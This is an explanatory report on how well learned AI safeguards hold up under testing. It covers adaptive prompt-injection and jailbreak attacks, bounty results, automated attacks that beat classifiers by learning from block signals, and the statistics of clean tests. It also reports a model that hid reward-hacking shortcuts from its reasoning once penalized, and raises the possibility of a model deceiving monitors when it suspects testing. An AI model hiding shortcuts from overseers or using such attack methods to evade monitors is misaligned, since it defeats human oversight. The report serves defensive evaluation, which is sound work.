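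The other two defenses held up as well as their designers had claimed. Both used *adversarial training*, in which designers repeatedly attack a model during training and teach it the correct answers. The better of the two labeled 47% of images correctly under attack. An unexplained defense can therefore provide real protection, though 47% is far from secure. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still holds up in tests, but that it works poorly for larger models, does not carry over to other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

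### Better testing and the same result

These failures changed how researchers tested their own defenses. Designers had tested almost none of the defenses published by 2017 against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share tested this way rose to a third in 2018 and to nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences to see whether better testing had produced better defenses.

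Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defenses. Most added no protection, and the rest were weaker than their designers had reported. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers, who all agreed that the attacks worked, except for one team that did not reply. They chose the thirteen to cover a range of ideas, not at random, but they reported the result for every one.

The attacks used existing tools and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Several defenses had many parts, but often only one or two mattered, so complexity did not slow the attackers much. However, no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses. People had to study each defense and adjust the attack to it, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate this work.

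Missing information did slow attackers down. Seven of the ten detectors from 2017 had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them before testing them. For the 2018 study, Carlini and colleagues report that rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as testing them. This delay came from details that the designers knew but had not published, and it ended once the researchers had working copies, even though they still could not say how the trained models reached their answers.

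### Twelve defenses for language models

Researchers who moved on to chatbots did not always keep up the better testing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complain that most new defenses were tested against either a fixed set of attacks or a general-purpose attack that nobody had adapted to the defense. Several members of the team work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell the kinds of model that these defenses protect. The team presented the work in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading security conference.

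They tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against ten of the twelve:

| Defense | Approach | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Spotlighting** | Marks the text that the model should trust | 99% |
| **Prompt Sandwiching** | Repeats the user's request after outside material | 95% |
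| **RPO** | Adds a protective instruction | 98% |
| **Circuit Breakers** | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| **StruQ** | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| **MetaSecAlign** | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| **Protect AI** | Filters text | 90% |
| **Prompt Guard** | Filters text | 94% |
| **Model Armor** | Filters text | 90% |
| **PIGuard** | Filters text | 71% |
| **Data Sentinel** | Checks whether a model still carries out a secret task | Over 80% |
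| **MELON** | Compares two runs of the model | 95% |

Some attackers could see the model's internals (white-box access), some saw only its answers and their probabilities, and some saw only the answers. Against RPO, an attack that used the model's internals succeeded 96% of the time and one that used only its outputs succeeded 98% of the time, so access to the internals gave attackers no advantage in this case. Nasr and colleagues think attacks that use a language model's internals are still unreliable in general. Hiding the weights may therefore protect a chatbot less than one might expect.

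A competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes also tested defenses against human attackers. The organizers disguised the models' names and did not tell participants which defenses were in place. In every challenge, at least one participant still succeeded. Participants and an automated attack both tried the same 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The automated attack succeeded in 69% within 800 attempts, while the participants as a group succeeded in all 29. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in about 75%. The group had an unfair advantage because many people tried each combination, while the automated attack ran only once on each.

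When the automated attack succeeded, it usually needed few attempts. The median was 22 against Model Armor on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46 against PIGuard, compared with 13 with no defense. A limit on attempts would therefore have to be strict to stop such an attack.

### What it was worth not to know

An automated attacker without access to Model Armor's secret models still succeeded against it 90% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate was lower, at 71%, against PIGuard, whose model is public.

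The comparison shows that keeping Model Armor's design secret did not make it hard to get past, but it does not show that publishing a filter makes it stronger. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the ordinary tasks in the test with no defense, 59% with Model Armor, and only 39% with PIGuard, so some of PIGuard's advantage against attackers may come from blocking more of everything. That advantage was also smaller on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, where attackers succeeded 56% of the time against Model Armor and 49% against PIGuard.

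MELON gives a cleaner comparison because the same kind of attacker faced the same defense with and without knowledge of it. MELON runs an AI assistant once with the user's request and once with a harmless substitute. If the assistant takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to the material the assistant read rather than to the user. This defense works better when attackers do not know about the substitute request.

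On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an attacker who knew nothing about the MELON defense succeeded in 76% of cases, while one who knew its published design and code succeeded in 95%. Secrecy therefore helped somewhat, but the defense was weak even against the attacker who knew nothing about it.

The competition suggests that ignorance can hinder people more than it hindered the automated attacker. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of participants' attempts at a task succeeded without MELON, but only 0.4% succeeded with it. On one version of GPT-5, the rate rose slightly with MELON, from 1.9% to 2.4%. These rates come from a single task, and participants differed widely in skill. With Prompt Guard, the success rate on one model rose from 9.3% to 23.8%, perhaps because participants kept resubmitting shorter versions of messages that had already worked. The shortest successful message won a prize.

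The study was also not designed to measure how long a defense delays attackers. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defense could be beaten at all, so they assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power. They also gave the automated attacker each filter's confidence score. An attacker who saw only whether a message got through might need more attempts. The people in the competition had less information and still succeeded, but nobody has shown how long a well-run secret filter would hold out against a typical criminal.

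### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The figures in the table are not a sound basis for ranking the twelve defenses, because Nasr and colleagues tested each defense mostly on the tasks its designers had used, and these differed. Attacks on Circuit Breakers had to get harmful information out of a chatbot, while attacks on Model Armor had to make an assistant misuse its tools. For Data Sentinel, the figure measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task in place of the user's. Nasr and colleagues got past this defense in every case.

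How often an attack gets past a defense also depends on the underlying model. With no defense, the automated attack succeeded 100% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% on GPT-5 Mini. It also succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Guard, so that defense may have done nothing, although the same rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have looked like an improvement. Nasr and colleagues think the attack would have beaten GPT-5 Mini too with a larger budget, but they did not test this.

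Measured success rates can also be misleading, because researchers often use a learned classifier to decide whether an attack has succeeded, and an automated attack may find messages that only fool this classifier. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a different set of defenses in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They got past all eight that they tried, with success rates consistently above 50%. Those rates are lower than most of Nasr and colleagues' figures, but still far too high for an assistant that can send emails or spend money.

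### What attackers learn from each attempt

If attackers do not need to know how a defense works, they are probably learning from how it responds to earlier attempts.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested this by using the language models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or judging a research paper fairly. Each attacker had up to 15 attempts and could see how the defender had responded to earlier ones, while the defender started afresh each time.

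In the July 2026 version of the paper, attackers succeeded in 0 to 1% of contests on the first attempt, depending on the defender. By the fifteenth, they had succeeded in 7.9 to 16.8%, and the rate was still rising. The abstract that Jain and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, instead gives 8.3 to 19.0%. In either version, a company that tested only the first attempt would have concluded that its model was almost perfectly safe.

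More attempts alone did not explain the increase. On three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers the same 15 attempts without showing them their earlier attempts or the responses. These attackers lost all 36 contests, while attackers who could see that history won 13 of 36. The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

These attackers benefited from seeing how the defender behaved and never needed an explanation of the model. A company may therefore slow attackers more by limiting what they learn from each response than by hiding the design. But a chatbot has to answer its users, so it has to reveal more than Swire's hidden camera does.

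The company can also learn from each attempt. In another test, attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31% when defenders could remember earlier rounds, and to 15% when the attackers' instructions were also adjusted for defenders with memory. But the company would have to recognize connected attempts across different conversations or accounts.

Attacks that worked on one model usually failed on the others. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, the attacks worked 67% of the time against the original model and 12% against a different one. This looks better for defenders than earlier research on image classifiers, where attacks often carried over between models. But it also means a company learns little about its own model from attacks on somebody else's. Of the three models, Claude Opus 4.6 was the weakest at keeping a password secret, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest at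 rejecting false claims of authority.

These defenders were language models following instructions, with no separate filter, and companies have since released stronger models. The attackers were also language models and sometimes refused to attack. Skilled human attackers might have done better.

### When training puts pressure on a safeguard

A safeguard can come under similar pressure even without an attacker. Developers often train a model by rewarding some behaviors and penalizing others. Training then favors whatever avoids the penalty, which may be better behavior or just behavior the penalty misses.

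Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this to check for problems such as shortcuts, where a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

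After the penalty, the reasoning was a less reliable guide to what the model was doing, although someone who looked only at the 61% might have thought the penalty had worked. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning.

A company that trains a chatbot to avoid setting off a learned monitor is in effect running an adaptive attack on that monitor, with far more attempts than any outsider could make. Nobody has to plan the attack or understand how the monitor works, because training adjusts the chatbot's weights in whatever direction lowers the penalty. If the company then finds fewer violations, the chatbot may be committing fewer, or the monitor may have stopped detecting them. It is hard to tell which if nobody can explain what the monitor responds to.

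### One failure against every case

Athalye and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an attacker needs only one way past a defense, while a defender has to show that there is none. This asymmetry applies to every kind of security, including encryption, but it is worse for learned safeguards because attackers can improve by trial and error.

Attackers can build on attempts that nearly get past a learned filter. The filter may give a slightly lower score to a message that is slightly better disguised, and even if it hides its scores, attackers can see which messages it blocks. They do not need to understand why an attempt nearly worked, and their method can fail on every other filter as long as it works on this one. By contrast, someone who guesses all but one bit of an AES key correctly cannot tell that they were close, because the decrypted message still looks random.

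Not knowing how a filter works hurts the defender more than the attacker, because the defender needs to know more. To say that the filter will stop the next attack, its designers have to know something about messages nobody has sent yet. They could get this from an explanation of how the filter works or from a proof, but for an unexplained filter they have neither.

The failure of these defenses does not prove that every learned safeguard will fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested defenses that stayed the same while attackers worked on them, but a company that runs its own filter can retrain it after an attack or ban the attacker. The published defenses were also mostly research projects, and the public filters were much smaller than Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

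Many attackers do not adapt. Nasr and colleagues think filters are still useful because they are easy to add and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, though combining several filters did not stop adaptive ones. Their results support this better for some filters than for others. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a standard attack that anyone could copy succeeded 30% of the time with no defense. PIGuard reduced this to zero but greatly impaired performance on ordinary tasks. Prompt Guard reduced it only to 26%, and Model Armor to 28%.

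## What tests can show about a safeguard nobody understands

A safeguard that stops every attack in a test may still let some through later. Testers can use a simple statistical calculation to estimate from that result how high the failure rate could be. The calculation requires no information about how the safeguard works, so it can be used even for a filter that nobody can explain.

### The rule of three

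Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, a run of 300 trials would be free of failures less than one time in twenty.

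The rule requires the trials to be independent and a fair sample of what the safeguard will face in use. Testers of AI safeguards struggle to meet either condition.

### A clean test of Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant that can run commands on a user's computer. It used to ask the user's permission before running most commands. In *auto mode*, a classifier decides whether to allow them instead, and probes look for hidden instructions in the material Claude reads. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most individual and team subscribers would get this mode by default from August 14.

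Anthropic had commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test it. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. For each model, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3/720, or about 0.4%.

But ten runs of one scenario are not independent, because a model that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. Counting only the 72 scenarios gives a bound of 3/72, or about 4%, and the test supports a bound somewhere between that and the earlier figure.

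Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, show how much repeated attempts can depend on each other. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's figures that when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 25 would succeed more than 99% of the time. The success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, so some cases must have been much harder than others. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding setting, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards, so how well a model resists attacks in one setting is a poor guide to how well it will resist them in another.

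The Trajectory Labs test also shows little about auto mode itself, because the three Claude models resisted nearly every attack even with auto mode switched off. The average success rate was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had only about two attacks left to stop. The testers had also fitted their attacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Jain and colleagues found that attacks that work on one model often fail on another, so these attacks were probably easier to resist than attacks made for the newer models.

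### Which assumption failed

Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a targeted attack succeeded in 60 to 80% of a small sample of attempts.

The small sample does not matter much here. If someone succeeds in eight of ten attempts, for example, the true success rate is probably between 44% and 97%. Even the low end of that range is far above both 0.4% and 4%, so correcting for the repeated runs would not have made the original bound a good prediction.

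The 0.4% bound assumed that the test represented what auto mode would face, and that assumption failed. Trajectory Labs tested attempts to make Claude follow malicious instructions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed any malicious instructions from the website. The bound may still be right for attacks like the original 72, but it never applied to other kinds, and the rule of three can't show that the testers left a kind out.

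Rehberger also chose his attack after seeing which defenses Anthropic had described, as an attacker would. A random sample can't represent attackers who look for whatever it missed.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that Anthropic told Rehberger the behavior was working as designed. When it announced auto mode, Anthropic had already said that the mode does not eliminate risk and advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Willison responded to the announcement by asking for more independent confirmation. He and Rehberger recommend running such assistants in an isolated environment, which limits the files and network connections they can reach. Engineers write those limits as explicit rules, so they apply even when a classifier misses an attack.

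### One safeguard with several miss rates

Other tests of auto mode gave very different results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, added synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

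In another study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. Auto mode missed 11% of the same commands. Anthropic had earlier reported a miss rate of 17% on real traffic. *Measuring the Permission Gate* then independently tested an earlier version on tasks where the extent of the user's permission was unclear. It found a miss rate significantly higher than 17%, partly because the classifier did not check edits to files.

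| Cases used in the test | Share that got through |
|---|---|
| Prompt injections fitted to an older model | 0% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Real traffic, earlier version | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, earlier version | Significantly more than 17% |

These figures are consistent because each describes a different set of cases. The 0% also includes attacks that Claude resisted without help from the classifier. But a customer who sees only one figure could form almost any opinion of auto mode, depending on which one it is.

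In Apollo's second round of tests, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of the attacks that version had caught. When a programmer corrects a written rule, other people can often work out which cases the change will affect. Nobody could have done this by reading the classifier's weights, so Anthropic needed a test to find out that it had stopped catching some attacks.

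Tests are more informative when they compare two safeguards on the same cases. The 1,053 testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the human tester had approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode had allowed. The testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

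The testers were working on somebody else's project in an artificial environment, and might have been more careful with their own files. Still, Claude Code's real users approve 97% of requests, so many probably click without reading. Someone who has to choose between auto mode and a tired human can reasonably choose auto mode without knowing how it works. The comparison does not show that either is good enough for a computer that holds valuable secrets.

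### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced a harder version of this problem decades ago. Regulators expected the software that controls an airliner to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours of flight. To show this by the rule of three, a maker would need three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, of testing without a failure. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce that to 340 years.

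The software researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined the problem in 1993. They asked what a long run without failures should lead people to expect if they knew nothing about the failure rate beforehand. If a system has run for T hours without failing, then on a standard way of representing that ignorance, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

T/(T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. To claim much higher reliability, people need strong reasons from outside the test. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that engineers' other evidence, such as a careful development process or experience with similar programs, could justify a figure like one failure in a billion hours.

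An AI company may not need anything so extreme. If it wanted fewer than one attack in a million to get through, three million independent failed attacks would be enough evidence, and a computer can generate that many. But Littlewood and Strigini assumed that the test cases resembled real use. Aircraft engineers can estimate how often pilots meet strong winds, and the winds do not change in response to the software. Attackers change their methods in response to a safeguard, so three million failed attempts with familiar methods may be weak evidence that a new method would fail.

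Testing works much better for measuring how often a filter interferes with innocent users. They send millions of messages a day and are not trying to be blocked, so last month's messages are a good guide to next month's. Anthropic reports that its newer classifiers flagged 0.05% of real queries during a month of traffic, and there is good reason to expect a similar rate the next month. The same system's record against attackers needs more careful interpretation.

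### The record of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of a learned safeguard that a company has tested heavily and deployed. Anthropic has mainly tested whether anyone can find a universal jailbreak.

In the first large test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. Sharma and colleagues counted a jailbreak as universal only if one strategy produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. Participants may still have obtained some forbidden answers, which matters most when the attacker is an expert who needs help with only one step of a weapons project.

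This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic also tested a more practical version with 10,000 computer-generated attack messages. The messages succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. These attacks were fixed in advance, and the 3,000 hours of human testing had been done on the prototype, not the new version.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version meant to block questions about chemical weapons. For five days nobody got past it on all eight questions. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, five days without a failure give a 5/(5 + 2), or 71%, chance of two more, so the failure should not have been very surprising. Anthropic had also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day.

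The 339 participants who answered at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the demo. Anthropic pointed out that they had two advantages over real attackers. They learned right away from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have retrained them and responded to suspicious accounts.

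Cunningham and colleagues later tested four designs with similar methods. They counted a *high-risk vulnerability* when an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They counted an attack as universal if it did this for all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
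|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Previous generation** | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| **One classifier that reads question and answer together** | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| **Two classifiers in sequence** | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None in the bounty program |
| **Probe followed by a classifier** | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the last system, which Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, this suggests that similar participants would find fewer than one in about 580 hours. That is limited reassurance, because 580 hours is only about fourteen weeks of full-time work for one person. The true rate could be much lower, but a test this short could not show that.

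Cunningham and colleagues describe this system as the most robust of the four, and it did have the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but that rate comes from a single vulnerability. If the system were no better than the previous generation, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as good as the two classifiers in sequence, they would have found one or none about 48% of the time. The tests therefore provide some evidence of an improvement over the previous generation, but almost none of an improvement over the design just before it.

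Even these calculations are generous, because they assume the attempts are independent. One person may send thousands of variations on the same idea. The questions, prizes and underlying chatbots also changed between some of the tests.

Test results for the system with two classifiers in sequence depended heavily on who the testers were. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak, but according to a footnote, experts outside the program found some using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore did not show that the system could withstand better-equipped testers.

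### An attacker that does not get tired

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported a fully automated attack that succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. The institute identified Anthropic's system by its record of one fully successful attack in 3,700 hours. That record comes from the 2025 demo, so the result should not count as a test of Anthropic's newer system, which uses a probe.

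Anthropic confirmed that this was the first fully automated attack of its kind that it knew of, and that the attack would have qualified as a universal jailbreak in its bounty program. OpenAI confirmed that it was the first automated attack to succeed against its input classifier without starting from a human-written attack. Both companies received the results before publication and developed specific countermeasures, which they were still testing with the institute.

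The only feedback the automated attack needed was whether the classifier had blocked each message. It used about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system, roughly twice the number of attempts made by participants in the 2025 demo (about 300,000), and cost about $330. After this, hours of human effort are no longer a good measure of how hard a filter is to get past.

The low price does not include most of the work. The institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The accounts used against OpenAI were also exempt from bans. An ordinary customer who triggered the classifier that often would probably lose access long before succeeding.

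The institute therefore recommends monitoring patterns across many messages as well as judging each one separately. A classifier that considers only one message cannot tell a person's first attempt from their 600,000th. A company can count each account's blocked messages without explaining why any of them were blocked, and this makes the classifier harder to attack even if its blind spots stay the same.

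### Tests that do not cover the whole system

A safeguard also has to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that red teaming would not have revealed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where it collects human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had screened these people, but often with checks too weak to stop those who might seek help with chemical or biological weapons.

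Anthropic later had a model search these exchanges for misuse, and staff read 62 transcripts. That model is also a learned safeguard, and any misuse it overlooked would be missing from the transcripts that staff read.

The people who tested the classifiers during those eleven months got real results, but those results applied only where the classifiers were running. Knowing how the classifiers work would also not have revealed that some traffic was not passing through them. Finding that out required checking where the traffic went, which an ordinary audit of the company's systems could have done.

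### Yardsticks that nobody can explain

Testers need a way to decide whether a safeguard gave the right answer. People can label a few thousand messages by hand but not millions, so companies often use another learned model to judge the answers. Anthropic uses its own models to grade Claude's responses in safety evaluations, with human review as an extra check.

An automated grader can affect a test's results in small ways. During the 2025 demo, the grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of the submissions for one question. Sharma and colleagues calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if they had rerun the grader with corrections. They also regraded the submissions of the two participants who had passed seven questions but not the eighth, because an error there could have changed the main result.

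The problem is larger when a test defines success as agreement with the judge. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a new monitor at Anthropic. After Claude answers a user, the monitor asks it to assess whether the conversation was potentially harmful, what kind of harm was involved and how urgently a person should look at it. On Claude Fable 5, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

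The 78% figure measures how often the monitor agrees with a stronger classifier, whose own verdicts nobody can fully explain. The share of harmful conversations the monitor catches could be higher or lower. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. The monitor catches 78% of those, or 624, but nobody has measured how it does on the other 200. Its overall catch rate could be anywhere from 62%, if it misses all 200, to 82%, if it catches them all. The stronger classifier may also flag some harmless conversations.

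The two models may well miss the same kinds of harm. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the monitor, Anthropic trained it on assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then rewarded it partly for giving priority scores similar to that model's. If the stronger model doesn't recognize some kind of harm, the monitor probably won't either. A test that uses a similar model as the judge would then count their shared mistake as correct.

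Other evidence for the monitor does not depend on the judge in the same way. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, the monitor still caught nearly as many of those cases, including 80 to 90% or more of the fraud. This suggests the monitor learned something more general than a list of forbidden topics. It also led staff to a single business customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US center for missing and exploited children. In September it helped uncover a group using Claude Code to automate romance scams.

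These discoveries show that the monitor finds serious abuse that other safeguards missed. They don't show how much it misses, because nobody has a list of the abuse that went unnoticed. The best way to get such a list is to write examples of abuse and test the monitor on them. In the study of Claude Code's users, researchers inserted a command they already knew was dangerous, so they didn't need a model to judge who was right. A company could regularly send its monitor harmful conversations written by specialists and count how many it flags. This would measure only the kinds of harm the specialists thought of, but those would at least be different from the kinds a model thought of.

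Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. In a million conversations, the monitor would catch about 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Anthropic therefore groups flags by customer every night and sends staff the accounts with several high-priority flags in one day, so a single mistaken flag is unlikely to matter.

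The monitor also did badly when Anthropic used it to block messages immediately. Attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could tell from each refusal that they needed to try something else. So Anthropic uses it like Swire's hidden camera, without telling users that it has flagged them. Anyone who read only the 78% figure might expect the monitor to be good at both flagging and blocking.

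It may be less suited to catching Claude's own misbehavior, although it has recorded some cases of Claude acting without a user's permission. 凤凰网 notes that a model that can deceive people in its answers could also lie in its assessment. Testing might not reveal this, because a deceptive model could give honest assessments whenever it suspected it was being tested.

### A biased sample

Using a learned judge to select the cases people examine can also distort a test. Anthropic compared sessions in auto mode with sessions in which users approved commands themselves. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the others. But the comparison included only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm. If those systems fail to flag some kind of harm, neither percentage includes it.

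The comparison could still be fair if the systems miss the same share of harm in both groups, but nobody has shown that they do. People had also chosen which mode to use, and those who preferred to approve commands may have been doing riskier work. The experiment with dangerous commands avoids both problems, because everyone received a command that the researchers knew was dangerous, but the work was artificial. The two studies support the same conclusion and have different faults, so they are more convincing together than either is alone.

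### Who can run the tests

Most of the evidence about learned safeguards comes from the companies that sell them or from testers they invite. The British institute has tested leading AI companies' safeguards for two years and says it found successful jailbreaks for every model it tested. Cunningham and colleagues also thank FAR.AI and CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, for attacking versions of Anthropic's system. These testers can often get access that customers don't have, such as accounts the company will not ban.

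Bug bounties bring in more people, but participants usually see only what a customer would see and get paid only if they succeed, so a skilled person may leave if the first few hours go badly. Anthropic runs bounty programs for its classifiers through HackerOne. In the 2025 test, it counted people as active participants if they had made at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. Some of the 183 active participants may therefore have done very little, and we can't tell from the total of 3,000 hours how much time the best attackers spent.

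Access to people and records can matter as much as access to a model. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, after some of Anthropic's models reached the open internet by mistake during cybersecurity tests. METR may read transcripts from before and after the incidents and interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information. An investigator with this kind of access could discover that a classifier was switched off for part of the traffic, which they could not learn by attacking the classifier from outside.

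Companies still decide how much of the evidence the public sees. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that its protections against weapons misuse are adequate, is a redacted version of an internal document. Anthropic says the missing material includes business secrets and information that could help attackers. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, since a list of successful jailbreaks would be dangerous to publish. But a company can publish how many people attacked a safeguard, how long they spent and how successful they were without describing their methods, as Anthropic has often done.

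Testers who need a company's permission may also hesitate to embarrass it. Rehberger attacked Claude Code, which anyone could buy, and published what he found. He could do this because it runs on customers' own computers. A filter that screens requests about biological weapons is harder to test this way, because an uninvited researcher's requests look just like a criminal's and the researcher may lose their account.

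### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to test their most capable general-purpose models, including by attacking them, and document the results. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it promise safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks, including jailbreaks. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. After release, they must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model.

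California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators to check whether their protections work. When they release a new frontier model, they must also say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. But it does not require a company to hire outside evaluators, so a company that used none could comply by saying so.

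Neither the code nor the California law sets a maximum failure rate for a safeguard, and neither requires anyone to explain how a learned safeguard produces its outputs. Both give companies a lot of freedom to choose which attacks to test and what counts as success. Auto mode's miss rate varied widely from one test to another, so two companies could report very different figures for equally good filters. To get comparable results, a regulator would have to specify the test cases, the testers' access and the number of attempts, and keep changing the cases so that companies could not train their filters to pass.

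## Whether a learned safeguard can be explained or proved safe

Stricter laws could bring better tests, but for attacks nobody has thought of, a filter's designers would need to explain how it works or prove something about what it does. Researchers have made progress on both, though mostly with models much smaller than a commercial filter or guarantees much narrower than its users need.

### Understanding a model with 32 weights

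Interpretability is the study of how trained models work inside. Some researchers in this field want to explain entire models, and *AlgZoo* (2026), by the research group ARC, shows how far they are from doing so. It presents a collection of tiny models, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, that do simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest model that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights and failed. Llama Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million weights, about 200,000 times as many as the model ARC failed to understand.

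ARC counts a model as explained only if researchers can calculate its accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without trying it on examples. For a model with 10 weights that compares two numbers, they calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, which was very close to the measured rate. They could then choose better weights by hand and build a version that is always right.

The 432-weight model handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the model's 16 internal units do. One keeps track of the largest number so far. Most of the other 11 have too many connections for the same approach to work. ARC could not turn its partial explanation into a good estimate of the model's accuracy.

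A filter's designers may not need to explain everything about how it works. Even a partial explanation would be useful if it helped them predict which messages the filter will miss.

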